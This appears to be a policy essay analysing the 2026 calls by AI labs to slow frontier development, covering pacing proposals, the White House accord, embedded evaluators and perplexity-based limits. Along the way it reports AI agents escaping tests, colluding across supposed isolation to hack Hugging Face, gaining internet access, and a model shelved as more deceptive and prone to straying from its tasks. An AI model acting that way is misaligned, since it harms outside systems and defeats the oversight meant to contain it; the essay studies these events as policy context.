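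Those calling for a slowdown have also made some sacrifices. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, adds that AI stocks fell in the days after the calls. The delay is the better evidence because OpenAI chose it and it postponed access to a great deal of money. However, a company might also prefer not to sell shares in the middle of a safety scandal. The fall in share prices directly hurt listed companies such as Google's owner, but it affected OpenAI and Anthropic only insofar as investors might later pay less for them. Karpf notes that Anthropic did not delay its own share sale. Anthropic's early commitment to embedded evaluators and the training delays at both companies were also sacrifices.

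These costs are hard to reconcile with a call made purely for profit, but they are small compared with the value of a lasting lead or an antitrust exemption. Karpf's objection suggests a way to get better evidence of the companies' motives. They could let a government agency choose and pay the evaluators, with the power to publish what they find. Giving up control over what the public learns would be a much smaller loss for a company that wants real supervision than for one that wants only the appearance of it.

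## The AI slowdown calls of 2026 and their results

Some changes have already followed the companies' calls, but it is hard to tell which of them the calls caused. In the same months, AI agents broke into other companies' computers, Americans prepared to elect a new Congress, and AI began to improve faster. Any of these could have made companies and governments more cautious even without the calls.

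### From a pause letter to a pacing plan

The best-known earlier call came from outside the leading labs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading lab paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company a few months later. Amodei now writes that slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time.

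In June 2026 Anthropic itself called for a way to pause AI development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that month, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Anthropic kept racing, and released a new model, Claude Fable 5, the same week, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

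In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. The staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed at the end of the month. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in early September and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

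Amodei gave two reasons for the essay he published on September 12. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

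1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

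Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one of the three that does not require a company to slow down, regardless of what its rivals did.

The heads of other AI companies responded within hours. According to Berkowitz, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through.

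President Trump rejected the idea the next day. At a golf tournament in Ireland, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics. His science adviser told the labs they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous (*Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping*, 2026).

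### What rivals learned about one another

Of the endorsements, Musk's probably changed people's beliefs about the endorser the most. He had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls in 2026, so his agreement was news, unlike a habitual signer's. But like the others, his endorsement did not commit him to slowing down.

There is little sign that the endorsements changed the companies' plans. Google had released four models in seven weeks by November 18, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On November 10, Musk predicted that his company's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. The releases suggest that no lab came to trust its rivals' restraint enough to hold back. They don't show that anyone lied, because the companies had probably started work on some of these models before September.

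The first step of Amodei's plan had a clearer effect. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic had made a specific, unconditional promise, so OpenAI could copy it without waiting for a negotiation. The Hugging Face attack is another possible explanation, because OpenAI already needed to reassure people and METR had investigated its agents in August. Anthropic's example probably sped up a step that OpenAI had good reasons to take anyway.

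### An idea becomes respectable

A call can also change what people think others will accept. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the pause letter. In September 2026 the leaders of all three companies supported a slower pace, so it was no longer accurate to say that only outsiders wanted a slowdown.

Support spread beyond the usual advocates. Ten days after the essay, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) defended the idea to people who want faster technological progress, with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In November, *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) described a "fragile consensus" in Washington and San Francisco that grew and shrank by the week. Leicht opposes a pause because a country might have to resume in a worse position, but thinks policymakers will try pacing soon.

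But public alarm had been growing before the essay. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI, and legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session so they could act. Berkowitz points out that the midterm elections were 51 days away and that candidates had realised they could win votes by cracking down on AI. Coxon's resignation had also made the news that week.

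The concern therefore can't be attributed to the calls, but they probably made it easier for people inside the industry, and for people who like AI, to express it in public. They may also have made the subject more partisan. Soon afterwards, former President Obama and former Vice President Harris demanded public oversight, as Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* describes, while the president told reporters that the critics were predicting things that wouldn't happen.

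Pacing, the idea that became respectable, was also vaguer than what the 2023 letter requested. Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. He writes that it is easy to favour pacing but much harder to defend any particular way of doing it, since all of them have flaws. A politician and a lab can both support pacing even if their positions have almost nothing in common.

### The White House accord

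The calls have not yet produced a law that changes the payoffs of racing. The nearest thing to an official response came on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, the chipmaker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

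- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and keep it from getting into other computer systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

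The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These terms do not limit how fast a company may train or improve its models, even if it adopts all four layers.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. It has some parts of a complete pledge, namely a promised act and the beginnings of a check, but Mascellino mentions no deadline or penalty. Because the promise is definite, critics could press a signatory that refused to let in an outside auditor to explain why.

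The September call may also have contributed little to the accord. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump had signed an order in early June setting up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, so the administration already preferred voluntary oversight. The passage on unintended hacking came after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. Those incidents are enough to explain most of the accord's contents. The part most likely to reflect Amodei's influence is the use of outside evaluators, which he had put at the top of his plan 17 days earlier.

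From the start, the signatories interpreted the accord differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters it was only "a start", whereas David Sacks wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. If other officials take Sacks's view, the accord could make a binding limit less likely, because the White House can say it has already dealt with the problem.

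### Bills that nobody has passed

Some of the draft legislation predates the September calls, and OpenAI was asking for federal rules before Amodei's essay. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that on June 2 OpenAI proposed federal rules that would have written recent state laws into national law, and that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft bill the same week.

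In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted after the essay and had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) explains that the bill would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

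Amodei's second essay, on November 30, was firmer on that point. It outlined five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with both positions but thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice is still badly inadequate.

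The leaked bill shows why a bill's text is more informative than a call for a law. It also shows that a public call can help critics, who could compare the draft with what Amodei had said in September. The backlash may have moved Anthropic towards the stronger position it took in November, although the company might have revised an early draft anyway.

The midterm elections will do more than essays to determine whether any of these ideas becomes law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and describes growing demands for new restrictions. So far, the calls have changed what bills contain and who supports them, but not what a lab loses by racing.

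### Evaluators inside Anthropic

The calls may also have brought labs closer to a new form of restraint that rivals can check. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to checking any pacing commitment. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and would watch training as well as finished models. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and in October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

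Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Karpf (2026) answers in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who finds that Anthropic has broken a promise can report it, but cannot fine the company or stop a training run.

METR's first publications partly answer the worry that evaluators will flatter the companies they work with, because METR criticised Anthropic when the company was about to sell shares to the public. In October METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehaviour was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November METR said that an earlier Anthropic report had understated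 how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The same work shows a limit on how much outsiders can learn. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, because publishing it might have helped other developers speed up. The reason is plausible, but it means rivals have to trust METR's summary. An agreement between labs would require each lab to trust evaluators' conclusions without seeing all the evidence behind them.

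Evaluators inside one company also do not stop a race. If OpenAI and Google could see that Anthropic had slowed, they would still have to decide whether to follow. In the stag hunt, knowing that Anthropic had slowed could be enough to make them follow. For now, they would mainly learn from METR's reports that Anthropic is speeding up.

### A hotline, a waiting period and a yardstick

The September calls asked for international agreement, and a small part of that came within weeks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauds this in a footnote to his second essay.

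The calls were probably not the main reason for the hotline. Superville and Tang had expected the two presidents to discuss AI even as Trump was rejecting a slowdown, and a channel for reporting accidents is a natural response to the accidents of that summer. The hotline could still be useful later, because countries that adopted something like Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing would need a way to tell each other about a failed test. But it carries only what each side decides to report, so neither government can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI.

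Amodei considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement with China. He thinks an agreement to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

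The second essay turned the speed limit into a rule a company could follow. After training a model that advances the frontier, a lab would wait before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, which The Next Web describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick.

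Suppose a text consists of two words, and the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4, which means the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words. A model that gave every word a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. A shared limit might forbid labs from going below a certain perplexity on an agreed text until auditors had approved their safeguards.

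On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and labs could easily game it, for instance by leaving the kind of text the test uses out of a model's training. Kaplan also thinks such a limit would push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A model can gain abilities this way without getting better at predicting text.

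Navies found a similar way round the Washington treaty of 1922 by building cruisers instead of battleships. Kaplan's objection is strong against a limit that uses perplexity alone, but weaker if labs combine perplexity with tests of what models can do. His employer may also have an interest in which measure is chosen, since any single measure will suit some labs' methods better than others.

This exchange is the best evidence that the calls have begun to produce something more specific than agreement in principle. In September the companies agreed that they should slow down. By December two leading companies were publicly discussing which measure a limit should use, and each had published figures for it. The incidents explain why companies wanted better containment, but they don't readily explain why rivals started comparing measurements. Neither proposal commits anyone to a limit, and no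 lab has said what score would make it stop.

### What the callers gained

The calls do not seem to have made it harder to raise money. Two and a half weeks after Altman's endorsement, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Anthropic's share sale in November broke records. The share price then fell below its starting level for a time, but on November 30, when Amodei announced a training delay and the 14-day wait, it was up about 8 percent in early trading.

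One morning's share price is weak evidence on its own, but there is no clear sign that investors withheld money from those calling for a slowdown. If they had, the calls would have been costly signals. Investors may have expected the slowdown to be mild, or thought a safer company was worth more.

The political results were mixed. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman of Trump's movement, and the endorsements led to the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit. But Amodei also took part in the accord, and his proposals are now part of the debate over federal law. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. The timing fits that explanation, since Congress was already becoming active, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the industry was responding to frightening recent events.

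### Who held back, and why

Two companies showed restraint that outsiders can date. The table gives the reasons the companies themselves offered.

| Restraint | When | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Announced August 18 | Its agents had escaped a test and hacked other firms |
| OpenAI delays the launch of an Astra model | The week before the September 12 essay | Stronger safeguards, especially on cybersecurity |
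| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Reported September 28 | The model fell short in alignment tests |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model | From November to January at the earliest | Security and alignment work, with no incident |
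| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new frontier models in capabilities research | Announced November 30 | A first step towards a speed limit |

The first two came before the September call, so it cannot have caused them. The staff letter came three weeks before the August pause and could have influenced it, but Altman attributed the pause to the hacking.

OpenAI's second pause began eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, so the two may be connected. The trigger seems to have been less serious than the Hugging Face attack, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work. Perhaps the endorsement had lowered the company's tolerance for risk, or made it awkward to carry on as usual. But there had also been many more incidents by then. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked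 for. Those incidents might have led OpenAI to stop its training runs even without Altman's endorsement.

OpenAI's account of its pause, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), suggests that the company stopped to fix problems rather than to slow development. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Work resumed once the company had made changes like these. OpenAI also kept launching products during the pause, including a personal assistant on September 29.

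OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model did not meet company standards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was given. A company with no interest in slowing down might also hold back a model like that. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, and the public debate may have helped make them stricter. But a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale in November, so the shelving delayed OpenAI by only weeks.

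The security incidents therefore best explain all four of OpenAI's decisions, either directly or through the stricter standards that followed. The incidents also prompted Amodei's essay. When one event leads to a call and then a pause, the call can be mistaken for the cause of the pause.

Anthropic's restraint is different because, according to Amodei, the delay to its next model did not follow any security incident or credible fear of one. The company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei presents such measures as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He would also have looked foolish if his own company had done nothing after he asked everyone to slow down.

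His fears may have led to the essay and the delay separately, and Anthropic might have waited even if it had said nothing publicly. Even so, the case for an effect is stronger at Anthropic than at OpenAI. So far, the September call seems to have restrained the company that made it more than any of the companies it addressed.

### The pace since September

The companies' models have kept improving quickly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speedup comes from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy, based on what it expects from future models.

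OpenAI has published a record of its base models' *pretraining loss* (the logarithm of perplexity) on the company's own code. METR calculated from these figures, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. By the usual rules of thumb about computing power, the decline should have slowed, because each further improvement needs much more computing power than the last.

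Neither figure can show that the calls failed. METR is comparing this year with earlier years, and most of this year had passed before September 12. The models it measured in October resulted largely from decisions made months earlier. Real restraint could also fail to show up in such figures. If Anthropic progressed at twice its old pace but stopped completely for six weeks of the year, its average for the year would still be about 1.77 times the old pace.

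The measurements show that the restraint is small compared with the acceleration. In September, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

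He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once full self-improvement began. If each had to wait 14 days, the waits would add up to 84 days. That overstates the delay, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. If a new model made research twice as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait would set research back only seven days, or 42 days over six generations.

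Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, or 180 to 270 after the same correction. His recommended rule could therefore provide close to the time he thinks necessary, but the 14-day rule his company has adopted could not. Anthropic can reply that it chose 14 days because its rivals have not agreed to wait at all. In that case, the difference between 14 and 60 days is a fair measure of how much of the recommended wait Anthropic thinks it can't do alone.

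### Rivals who might catch up, and China

Critics of the calls warn that any lab that holds back risks being overtaken. Events this autumn tested that warning on a small scale. OpenAI's pause ended on October 1, and it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra that month. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model open only to selected users, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index. That looks like what the critics warned about, although Google must have been working on the model well before OpenAI paused. By November 18, OpenAI and Anthropic were both ahead of Google's newest release, Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI evidently kept its place among the leaders despite a few weeks of restraint, but these weeks can't show what a year-long pause would do.

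The other common objection is that an agreement among American companies won't matter unless China joins. Chinese labs took no part in the September endorsements, and Berkowitz saw no similar shift in China. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

China had some grounds for suspicion. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", and he wants to keep restricting exports to China while negotiating with it. He also backs three bills in Congress meant to restrain China's progress. Germans were suspicious of Churchill's naval holiday for the same reason. A call addressed to rivals and voters in the United States may need to reassure them that the country will keep its lead, but that reassurance makes the call less attractive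 to China, whose agreement it needs most.

The objection is right about a slowdown lasting years, which would use up the American lead over China. But it does not explain why American companies have done so little to slow down within that lead. If the lead is six months, Anthropic's six-week delay has used less than a quarter of it. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race that close. These companies could agree to slow down without Beijing's consent, but they have not yet done so.
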